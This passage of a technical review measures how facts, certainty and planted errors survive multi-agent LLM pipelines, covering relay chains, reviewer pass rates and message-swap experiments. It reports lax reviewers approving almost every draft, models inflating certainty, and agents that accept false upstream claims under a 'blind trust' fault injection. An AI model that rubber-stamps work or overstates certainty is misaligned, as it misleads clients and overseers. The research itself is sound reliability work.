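In fact-checking, the collector's rewriting left the separation almost unchanged, at 0.1484, so the loss came from the evaluator. A pass-through control on a different sample of claims supports this. When a stage forwarded the collector's report unchanged, the separation was 0.1418, compared with 0.1415 at the input. The control is not a demanding test, since identical texts have identical embeddings, but it rules out the extra stage itself as the cause and leaves what the evaluator writes. On that sample, the usual critical evaluator reduced the separation by 16.6%, and one that weighed points for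 and against each claim reduced it by 28.3%.

However, a higher separation does not always mean a better message. An evaluator that looked for reasons to believe each claim raised the separation to 0.2052, well above the input's, but it also pushed the final labels strongly towards "mostly true" and "true", a bias that a client would not want in a fact-checker.

The decider's labels are more direct evidence of harm. In a run on 50 claims, ten for each of five labels, the decider chose "half-true" for 48% and "barely true" for 42%. It never chose "mostly true", so it got all ten claims with that label wrong. A single agent spread its labels more widely.

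The distances deserve less confidence because the sentiment and triage results rest on only 50 cases each. Small samples inflate the measure, since averages of ten texts lie further apart by chance than averages of a hundred. The sample with the pass-through control had 500 claims and an input separation of 0.1415. Another test, on 50 claims at a time from the same dataset, gave a separation of about 0.43 when the evaluator changed little. The high figure for triage may therefore reflect the small sample, although the author suggests that triage categories are more distinct.

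Embedding distance is also only a proxy for what a reader can tell apart. Assessments tend to share stock phrases, which pull all the embeddings together even if the labels remain obvious. The study did not control for style or length. The first version of the paper also used Italian prompts on English texts in several experiments. With English prompts, the fact-checking loss dropped from 41.7% to 10.3% and the triage loss from 20.0% to 9.1%.

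### Texts passed on many times

Psychologists have studied chains of retelling since Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932. In 2024, Perez and colleagues ran a telephone game with language models and tracked changes in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked at facts instead in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models translate news stories, book summaries and film scripts out of English and back again, for up to 100 round trips. In one original story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after 100 round trips through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, and there had been an explosion.

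French did far less damage than Thai. A low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, also greatly reduced the damage. At temperatures near zero, the loss of facts was slight in the first two rounds and then stopped. These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current systems.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 Gemini 3 Flash agents and counted how many of 26 facts survived. On average 8.8 did (34%), and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city survived in every chain and the vote count in 30% of them, but hedges and quotations mostly vanished within a few steps. People who read the final texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

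The prompt told each agent to share "the important parts", so an agent that drops a minor percentage is following instructions. But *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on simulated societies of agents, warns that asking agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may make retention look better than it otherwise would.

Stated certainty can change even when the facts survive. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports up to five times, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and it agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average individual rater did. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one pass and 40% after five. In sentences from scientific papers, most of the change came with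 the first paraphrase.

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, by contrast, ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive, all drifted towards the same moderate level of certainty. This is partly compatible with Belem and colleagues' result, because a hedged sentence that drifts towards the middle becomes more certain. But such drift can't fully explain their result. They compared equal numbers of hedged and confident sentences, and most models still raised the certainty of hedged ones more often than they lowered that of confident ones. In the main example, a researcher's note that one-off costs may explain the lower margin could reach the client as a statement that they do.

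The agents in these chains only restated a text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gave models real editing work, such as splitting a ledger into one file per expense category. A fresh session then had to reverse the edit. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is an error. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, compared with 50% across all 19 models.

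About 80% of the damage came from round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, while many others left the document almost intact. The noisy chain, by contrast, has a constant error rate. With GPT-5.4, only 14% of runs had included such a failure after two edits, but 55% had after 20, so a developer who inspects a few handoffs may see nothing wrong. Newer models will probably do better, since OpenAI's scores on this test rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

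### Summaries of summaries

Long chains differ from single handoffs in several ways, so the total loss doesn't show which difference caused it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates the possible causes better than any other study here. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent plays a game once and writes a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, which plays a different version with the same rules. After eight agents, Liu compares the chain with a single agent that has played eight times and kept its full history.

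The designer's own notes state all the rules within the character limit, so the limit alone can't explain a bad note. The weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of games with such a note and in 0.6% without one. Yet all six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight games, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. Depending on the model, 19% to 48% of what the single agent gained from its history was lost in the notes.

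Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier games, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself lower performance. In another version, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could first read the records of all earlier games. For the stronger models, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the games where the loss was largest. With gpt-6.1-sol, the notes included 47% of the rules, up from 24%. Most of the loss therefore came from writing each summary from the previous one.

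The likely reason is the same as in the XOR example. A rule may become visible only to someone who compares several games. An agent that has seen one game and a short note can't tell which details will matter later, so it leaves them out of its own note. Each agent adds new evidence by playing, so it is not a relay, but much of that evidence never reaches an agent that could use it.

The games are artificial, 300 characters is very little, and longer notes reduced the loss. Still, many agent programs keep a running summary and update it with each new step, the arrangement that did worst in Liu's experiment.

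Some information is lost in the software around an agent, whatever the model writes. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how this software shortens a tool's result to fit a limit before the model reads it, and how a worker's finding is lost if nothing passes it to the agent that writes the conclusion. A developer who notices a missing fact should check the software before assuming a model's summary left it out.

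### Which messages preserve most

The safest message is the source itself, or a link that lets later agents open it. Liu's chain with complete records lost nothing. If the full record would overload the reader, the next best choice is a summary written from that record with the reader's question in mind.

Labelled fields can protect details that prose tends to drop. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 office scenarios in which one agent had to pass on facts along with rules about their use, such as who could see them. They scored each rule from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact) after it was passed on. The average was about 0.80 in free-text summaries and 0.57 when summaries were limited to 25 words, although nearly all the facts survived even then. When a summary left out a rule, the next agent had no way of knowing that the rule had existed.

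The wording of the rules mattered too. GPT-5-mini disclosed private details in 73% of cases when the message carried only a vague phrase such as "use discretion", and in fewer than 15% when it stated an explicit restriction. A separate field that listed the permitted audience cut disclosures to 0 of 48. But the researchers filled in that field from the known correct answer, and when they entered the wrong audience, the details leaked in 44 of 48 cases.

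So a field helps only if its content is right. Liu found much the same with notes. Telling agents to keep a structured ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out or left open barely helped, because the form can't supply a rule the writer hasn't worked out. Instructions to preserve meaning also have limited effect. When Belem and colleagues told models not to change the certainty of scientific sentences, on top of two other instructions, the share of distorted paraphrases fell only from 51% to 40%.

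Formal notation survives better than prose. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, and 17 of them preserved Python code almost perfectly through 20 edits, while recipes and fiction fared worse. Models train on a lot of code, so familiarity may explain this as much as the notation does.

Numbers are compact, but they preserve only what the sender chose to calculate. Probabilities worked well in Ao and colleagues' relay because the first agent had seen the whole question. In Chu and Shen's experiment, where the evidence was split between agents, those that exchanged probabilities did worse than those that exchanged the facts behind them. In the main example, the researcher should therefore send the revenue and profit figures, each with its source and any caveat in a field of its own. The analyst, writer and reviewer should also be able to read the filings.

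## Planted errors: how mistakes travel and what reviewers catch

Relay chains show how much of a message survives, but not what happens to a particular mistake. To find that out, researchers plant a known error at one point in a pipeline and check whether later stages copy it, build on it, drop it or fix it.

### Compounding and repair

A common argument against long pipelines is that small error rates compound. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The argument assumes that steps fail independently, that any failure ruins the result, and that no later step corrects an earlier error.

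If failures cluster on hard tasks, the chain does somewhat better. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time on easy tasks and 91% on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. The average is still 95%, but 65% of tasks now get through all ten steps.

Repair makes a larger difference. Suppose the work is either correct or wrong, and that a stage corrupts correct work with probability c and repairs wrong work with probability r. If p is the chance that the work is correct before the stage, the chance afterwards is

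p′ = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)r.

If each stage corrupts a correct item with probability c and repairs a wrong one with probability r, accuracy stops changing at r/(r + c), where corruption and repair balance. Each stage multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − r − c. With c = 0.05 and r = 0.20, the level is 80%, and the distance shrinks by a quarter at every stage.

| Further stages | No repair, from 95% | With repair, from 95% | With repair, from 60% |
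|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | 81% | 86% | 72% |
| 5 | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 57% | 81% | 79% |

The multiplication is the special case where r is zero. In the noisy chain described earlier, each stage flips a bit 10% of the time, so c and r are equal and accuracy drifts towards 50%.

The last two columns come from identical stages, which make good work worse and poor work better. In Proposition 3.2 of *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that another round of debate lowers expected accuracy exactly when accuracy is already above r/(r + c). The same holds for a pipeline if c and r stay constant from stage to stage, so adding a reviewer of average skill to a strong team can make its reports worse.

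An outside check on each change raises the limit. If a test accepts 90% of the repairs and only 10% of the harmful changes, the effective rates become r = 0.18 and c = 0.005, and accuracy tends to 97%. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's condition, if the work is already 95% correct and the test still accepts 90% of repairs, the test must block more than 81% of harmful changes for the extra stage to help.

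The model is too optimistic if some errors are undetectable at every stage. Suppose a fifth of errors are like this, and each stage repairs 25% of the others. Accuracy then falls from 95% to 78% after ten stages, close to the simpler model's 81%. But it never levels off, and after fifty stages it is 55%. How far errors compound therefore depends less on the average repair rate than on whether some errors can never be repaired.

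Planting errors measures r. Measuring c requires giving a stage correct work and counting how often it comes out wrong. Few of the studies below did this.

### Wrong figures in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline almost identical to the one in the main example. Each agent after the researcher receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer never sees a filing and can check the writer's 300-to-500-word narrative only for internal consistency.

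The experiment used 140 questions, and 346 numbers in the researcher's output were changed. Dollar amounts and other large numbers were moved up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. In the paper's illustration of the danger, a company's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the altered figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the result as sound analysis.

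They then looked for the errors in each stage's output. A gpt-4o judge flagged suspicious claims without access to the right answers, and a program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output of | Flagged by gpt-4o judge | Flagged by number matching | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
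| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline makes errors harder to detect, and that 23.7% survive undetected in the final report. The judge probably detects fewer errors partly for this reason, since a growth rate calculated from a false base is harder to question than the base. But these percentages are shares of all 346 errors, and the judge also can't detect an error in a figure the writer left out. In a separate run of theirs, with agents based on gemini-2.5-flash, 39% of the planted errors had disappeared from the final report although nobody had checked anything. Some of the 23.7% may therefore not be in the final report at all.

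That separate run compared three arrangements: no checks, a number-matching check after the reviewer, and the same check at each of the three handoffs plus a note giving the next agent the value to use instead.

| | No check | Final check | Checks at handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
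| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The drop to 16.2% is large and far beyond chance. It shows that a pipeline can remove most planted errors if something compares its figures with the correct ones along the way. The checks had reference values, so a developer with good source data could hope for 16.2%, but a model reviewer that only reads drafts would not achieve it.

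The experiment is weaker evidence that early checks beat late ones. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, since no agent came after it. Its 58.4% therefore also measures a pipeline without correction, and the 2.3-point difference from 60.7% is noise. A fair test of timing would let the final check send the report back for correction. In the earlier run, number matching still flagged 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so a late check that could send the report back might have removed many of them.

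The same reasoning casts doubt on the apparent loss of quality. The pipeline with handoff checks scored 0.51 points below the one with a final check, but only 0.23 below the one without checks. The final check couldn't alter the report either, so its 0.28-point lead over the run without checks must also be chance variation. The evaluator rated internal consistency without having the right figures, so a fluent report built on a false number could score well. Still, in a third of the cases that the handoff checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one, leaving a visible gap.

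Singh and Pawar also fit a model in which an error has to escape each check in turn. They report that the checks after the researcher, the analyst and the writer flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors. They infer that 89.3% of errors escape the last check, and that a number embedded in prose is almost impossible to recover. But the width of their confidence intervals implies that all three figures are shares of the original 346 errors, most of which were gone before the last check. About 85 remained in the writer's text, and the last check flagged 37. If those 37 were among the 85, it caught 43% of the errors that remained.

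Their advice to check the researcher's figures first is still sensible, because that check alone flagged nearly as many errors as all three checks together. But they didn't run a pipeline with only that check, and flagging an error did not reliably remove it. After the researcher's output was checked, 70.2% of the errors remained in the analyst's output.

Without checks, the analyst dropped about 5% of the errors it received, the writer 29% and the reviewer 8%. The writer probably dropped so many because a short narrative uses fewer figures. The reviewer was close to a relay, even though its job was to find problems.

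### Chains that keep the original question

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors shrank along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Every agent saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. In the main runs, the researchers planted no errors, so the agents made their own.

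The study split each answer into single claims and scored, from 0 to 1, how poorly reference facts and a model judge supported them. In three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with the reference facts, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Both can happen because an agent can lower the hallucination score by saying less. Jamshidi and colleagues traced claims from one answer to the next and classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as preserved errors and 7.3% as amplified errors. Agents deleted another 11.4%, and 3.8% were accurate claims that an agent distorted or needlessly removed. These shares can't be used as r and c in the two-state model because the classification has no category for correct claims that stayed correct.

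The headline fall from first stage to last may also have a simpler explanation, which is that LLaMA scores better than GPT-5.3 on this measure. GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs, and a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters always went last in the three-agent chains. LLaMA's average score matches the average for the last stage of those chains to six decimal places.

Other runs changed the order. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, still below the 0.42 it scored in first place. This suggests that roughly three-fifths of the fall came from the chain and the rest from the choice of models. The chain did not improve accuracy, though. The three agents scored 0.769, compared with 0.792 for a single agent and 0.815 for a single agent with retrieved documents.

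Access to the source may explain part of the contrast with the financial pipeline. An agent that sees the question can answer it independently and notice that the previous answer differs, which raises r. A writer who has only the analyst's text has nothing to compare it with. But the two studies differ in many other ways. The financial errors were figures that no agent could have known from memory, whereas photosynthesis probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The scores also measure different things, so the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

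Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran three Qwen models in six multi-agent layouts, including a sequential one, on questions that require facts from several documents. They put a factual error either into the task input that all the agents share or into one agent's input, while the others kept a clean copy.

On average across the six layouts, an error in one agent's input reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in the shared input reduced it by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate when there were no errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

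This is the best evidence here that a clean source protects a system, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because an error in the shared input also reaches more agents. And an agent that reads false evidence correctly will give a wrong answer, so we should expect a large loss. For the main example, this suggests that a slip in the researcher's notes should do limited damage if the analyst, the writer and the reviewer can all open the filing, but a mistake in the filing itself will probably reach the client.

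The effect of an error also depended on the layout of the agents. With the 14-billion-parameter model, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when every agent could exchange messages with the others, but only from 34% to 28% in a layout with rounds of feedback.

Yu and colleagues also disabled one agent's function and tried to identify the faulty agent. Choosing the agent whose output had changed the most was right only 43% of the time, because a working agent's output also changes when its input does. Subtracting the change that each agent had inherited from its input raised this to 77%.

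### Other kinds of fault

Communication between agents can fail in ways other than passing on a wrong fact. Engineers have long tested computer systems by fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that they do this because many communication faults are too rare, too unsafe or too dependent on timing to wait for in a live system.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 types of fault and three ways to inject them. The first is to alter an agent's instructions, for example by giving it two conflicting roles. The second is to intercept an agent's output and rewrite it, replacing a verified fact with a plausible false one or turning a "likely" claim into a definite one. The third is to change where messages go without changing their text, for example by sending an agent's message back to it until it is caught in a loop.

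Many of these faults trigger no error in ordinary software. A crash stops the program, but an agent that receives a plan missing an essential constraint will usually continue and produce output that looks finished.

Jia and colleagues tested three existing multi-agent systems. Designs that loop back to revise earlier work neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. The two-state model predicts such an advantage because each loop offers another chance of repair. But the three systems differ in more than whether they loop, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of what a feedback loop would add to a given pipeline.

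Stronger models were not always more robust. One of the faults, called blind trust, is an instruction to accept everything from another agent as true. With this fault, GPT-5 had a robustness score of 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 had 70.6%, according to a summary of the results in Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026). GPT-5 probably scored lower because it follows instructions more strictly, including bad ones. The result is a reason to avoid prompts that tell a reviewer to trust the analyst. It does not show how GPT-5 behaves without such a prompt, although *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) finds that agents can adopt a wrong answer from upstream even while citing the evidence against it.

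Good reviewers can make a pipeline score worse in these experiments, because a report of an error can be counted as the error itself. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes three agents that plan a trip, including a booking agent whose instructions name the wrong destination. An agent that reports this mistake has to mention the wrong destination, and the judge counted such reports as hallucinations. Searching for a planted number has the same weakness, because the search also matches "the $71.2 billion in the draft is wrong."

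Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Singh and Pawar shifted dollar amounts by at least 15%, and they expect their checks to miss more errors with shifts under 5%. A model's own mistakes may also look more plausible to a similar model than a number that a program altered at random.

### What an approval is worth

Describing a review stage, like describing a medical test, takes two numbers: how often it passes good work and how often it passes bad work. Suppose 80% of the drafts that reach a reviewer are good, and the reviewer passes 98% of good drafts and 95% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer approves 784 good ones and 190 bad ones, so approval raises the client's confidence that a draft is good from 80% to 80.5%.

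Another reviewer also passes 98% of good drafts but only 30% of bad ones. This reviewer approves 784 good drafts and 60 bad ones, so 93% of the approved drafts are good.

| | Passes 95% of bad drafts | Passes 30% of bad drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts approved | 97.4% | 84.4% |
| Approved drafts that are good | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| Rejected drafts that are bad | 38% | 90% |
| Information about the draft | 0.003 bits | 0.34 bits |

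The stricter reviewer's verdict carries about a hundred times as much information, but you couldn't tell this from a log of approvals. A 97.4% approval rate could come from a lax reviewer or from an excellent one whose colleagues rarely make mistakes, and you can plant errors to find out which.

The result also depends on how well the writer revises rejected drafts. Suppose the writer turns four out of five rejected drafts into good ones, whether or not they were good before. The share of good reports then rises from 80% to 91% with the stricter reviewer and to 80.5% with the lax one. In the two-state model, the strict reviewer and the writer together repair 56% of bad drafts (0.70 × 0.80) and spoil 0.4% of good ones (0.02 × 0.20).

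The model would predict a further gain, to 96%, from repeating the process, assuming the reviewer's second reading is independent of the first. But a reviewer who misses the same mistakes every time will approve them again, and an ideal reader would learn nothing from rereading a draft without new evidence.

A developer can estimate both pass rates by mixing altered drafts with clean ones and not telling the reviewer which are which. The test has to include a reasonably large number of drafts. If a reviewer passes 15 of 50 altered drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 19% to 44%. In the example above, an approved draft would then have between a 90% and a 95% chance of being good. The planted errors also have to resemble those the pipeline makes, since a reviewer may catch some kinds far more often than others.

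Singh and Pawar found such a difference when they asked five models to look for suspicious numbers in the researcher agent's output, before other agents had worked on it. Detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 87.0% for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. In the results reported by type, the models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A margin that jumps by ten points looks odd, but a cost figure that is 13% too high can easily look normal for a large company, and a reviewer can confirm the error only by checking the filing.

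They report no false-alarm rate for these models. A model that flagged every number would have scored 100%, so we can't judge from the detection rates alone how far to trust an approval from any of them.

### Models that review their own or similar work

In many pipelines the reviewer runs on the same model as the writer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude and three models from other developers then reviewed the work in 900 sessions.

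| Reviewer | Planted errors found per review |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0–23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.9–29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4–39.8% |

The ranges cover reviews with and without the original request. No reviewer found half of the errors in a typical session. Reviewing in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, gave no clear advantage, and a second pass did worse than the first. Using a different model did not always help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors in Claude's work than Claude did.

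Adding a second review shows whether reviewers miss the same errors. Two new sessions of Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one session of Claude and one of GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two sessions of GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be chance. Adding GPT-5.4 may therefore help because it is a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because it is a different model.

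The mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, still missed 65 of the 150 errors. Based on their separate results, they would have found about 64% together if their misses were unrelated, but they found 56.7%, so some errors are evidently hard for both to catch. Song cites a similar result from a 2025 analysis of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues (not the team that studied scaling in agent systems). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if there were four options and their mistakes were unrelated. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so switching to another leading developer's model may add less independence than it seems to.

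The ranking of reviewers depended on the kind of work. On an overall score that combines errors found with false alarms, Claude in a new session did best on code, scoring 40.7% to GPT-5.4's 37.2%. On tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model beat all four with Claude. The main example produces a written report, so the tutorial result slightly favours a reviewer from another developer.

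Song's comparisons deserve some caution. The headline pairs were the best of several combinations, with results ranging from 30.0% to 42.7% for two sessions of Claude and from 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs. A program matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions. In one set of runs, 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The records of Claude's reviews also contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.

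Every piece of work reviewed contained planted errors, so the study can't show how often these reviewers would reject good work. In most of the arrangements, only about a quarter to a third of the problems the reviewers raised matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real defects, but a writer who acted on all of them would make many unnecessary changes, each of which might spoil correct text.

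The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in model judges in general. In one evaluation, they scored below 55% accuracy and did worst at verifying evidence. The reviewer in the main example most needs to do this task well, and Singh and Pawar's pipeline did much of it by matching numbers, without a model. A developer could have a program compare every figure in the draft with the filing, and leave the model to judge whether the conclusions follow from the figures.

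## Swapped messages: does the receiver use what it is sent

Planted errors show whether a stage catches a mistake, but not what the stage would have done without the message. To find out, an experimenter can change only the message an agent receives, keep its model, instructions and documents the same, and compare the results. This tests a single handoff more directly than removing the sender, which can also change what other agents receive.

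### Sending a message and using it

A message can carry information that its receiver never uses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender observes or is about to do, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does.

In one study, pairs of small neural networks learned to play games in which each agent sends a message and then picks an action. The messages came to predict the sender's next action. But in 89% to 99.9% of test games, depending on the size of the game, changing the message made almost no difference to the other agent's choice.

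The messages predicted the sender's actions just as well when every agent received random messages instead of real ones, so the agents can't have developed the signals because they were useful. The link between messages and actions was a by-product of the design, in which each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. It mostly vanished when Lowe and colleagues used separate networks. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also concludes that an informative message does not guarantee communication.

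In the main example, the writer's draft contains a lot of information about the company, but a reviewer that approves every draft doesn't use it. Swapping in a draft about a different company would reveal this, because the reviewer would approve that draft too.

Deleting the message is a less reliable test than swapping it. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unusual inputs, so an agent may fail because a field it expects is blank, even if the usual contents were useless. A real message from another case avoids much of this problem because it looks like what the receiver normally gets.

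### Four messages for the same receiver

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, apply this idea to language models. Their agents exchange "latent" messages, which means that the sender passes on internal numerical states of its model instead of text. Everything else about the receiver stays fixed while it gets one of the following:

- no message
- a message from another case, which the same sender produced for a different problem in the same test set, with roughly the same length
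- a message of its own, which the receiver produced for the right problem with the same amount of computation
- the real message, which the sender produced for the right problem.

Two measures test whether the message changes the receiver's behaviour. Each is a distance between the probabilities the receiver assigns to the words of its answer under two conditions, and it is zero when those probabilities are identical. The first compares the real message with no message, to test whether having a message matters. The second compares the real message with one from another case, to test whether it matters which message the receiver gets.

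The other measures concern accuracy. Writing A for accuracy in each setting, the content-attributable gain is

A(real) − A(other case),

and the self-substitution gap is

A(real) − A(own).

The total effect of the message then splits exactly into two parts:

A(real) − A(none) = [A(other case) − A(none)] + [A(real) − A(other case)].

On 60 competition problems from MATH-500, the real messages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 15.00 points, or nine problems. Messages about different problems raised it by 8.33 points. Only the remaining 6.67 points, or four problems, depended on what the sender had produced for the problem being solved (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 12.50). This is weak evidence that the content helped, because the study made many such comparisons and used each real message in only one run.

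A message about the wrong problem still helped, possibly because the receiver could write at most 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning, and an unfinished answer scored zero. Any message that made the receiver reason more briefly would have raised the score, whatever problem it came from.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with no message. The middle row follows from the self-substitution gaps that Zhang and Emu report.

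| Message | MATH-500, 4B model | MATH-500, 8B model | GSM8K, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another case | +8.33 | +8.13 | −6.17 |
| Receiver's own | +8.33 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Real | +15.00 | +10.00 | −1.00 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the receiver scored 10.00 points higher with the real message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00, from 40 problems). Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the specific content of its message adds little. But a message about the wrong problem produced 8.13 points of that gain, so most of the gain probably didn't come from information about the problem.

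A large content gain does not show that the sender did useful work either. If the analyst copied the researcher's figures word for word, swapping in another company's figures would still ruin the report. The content gain would be large even though the analyst only relayed the figures. The comparison with the receiver's own message is more useful to a developer, because if the writer does equally well with its own analysis, the pipeline doesn't need a separate analyst.

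### Near-zero effects that hide larger ones

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the real message lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 1.00 point. A message from another problem lowered it by 6.17 points, which is 5.17 points more. The intervals for the 6.17-point drop and the 5.17-point difference both exclude zero, based on 100 problems with three runs each. The difference suggests that the receiver used the content of its messages, although a developer who saw only the 1.00-point drop would probably conclude that it ignored them.

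If receiving a message lowers the score by about six points and its content raises it by about five, the developer should look for a shorter or clearer way to send the content before removing the sender. However, a message about another problem may contain numbers that mislead the receiver. Part of the 6.17-point loss could therefore come from the wrong content, and the same amount of the 5.17-point gain would come only from removing that content. Measuring this harm separately would require another setting, with harmless filler in place of the message.

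The pattern also depends on the model. For the 8B model, the total was +1.67 points, made up of +3.96 for another problem's message and −2.29 for the specific content. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, neither model showed a clear effect. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, every interval for content or self-substitution included effects larger than one point, so even the small estimates don't show that a message made no difference.

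The changes in word probabilities also did not predict the changes in accuracy. In some runs on MATH-500, accuracy rose although the receiver's probabilities for the first word barely changed, and on the other sets, large changes in these probabilities often brought no gain in accuracy.

### The same design with text

These results come from small models that exchange internal states, so they provide little evidence about how useful text messages are. The design is easy to apply to text, which is simpler to save and replace than internal states.

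Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, had five agents each propose a solution to a problem, and an "integrator" read all five and gave the final answer. They saved the proposals and replayed them to the same integrator with one proposal present, removed, or replaced by neutral text with the same number of words. The neutral text works like the placebo messages in *PACE*. If F, R and N are the accuracies with the full set, with the proposal removed and with neutral text, then

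F − R = (F − N) + (N − R).

F − N is the value of the content, and N − R is the effect of merely filling the slot.

The study focused on proposals that gave a wrong answer but had helped the integrator in earlier runs. With Google's Gemma model, keeping such a proposal raised accuracy by 25.5 points compared with removing it and by 20.0 points compared with replacing it with neutral text (interval 7.6 to 32.2), so about four-fifths of the benefit came from the content. In one problem about rolling metal, a proposal contained a formula that gives the correct 7.00 mm but stated 1.73 mm as its answer. The integrator was right in 13 of 40 runs with this proposal and in none of 20 without it. Removing a different wrong proposal raised the integrator's success to 19 of 20 runs.

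Judging a stage by whether its own output is correct can therefore mislead. But Yang and colleagues picked these proposals because they had helped before, so a typical wrong proposal helps much less. Over all 1,000 problems, the integrator with five proposals scored 0.30 points lower than Gemma did alone (interval −2.10 to +1.60), although the two prompts also differed.

They also show that chance can easily look like an effect. When Gemma received exactly the same input twice, one answer was right and the other wrong in 2.1% of cases, compared with 7.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They retested 73 apparently helpful wrong proposals from Gemma 20 times each and confirmed that 34 helped, though they would expect at most 11 to 21 of those to be false positives. The average effect in the retest was about a third of the original estimate. For gpt-oss, the evidence that wrong proposals can help was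 weak.

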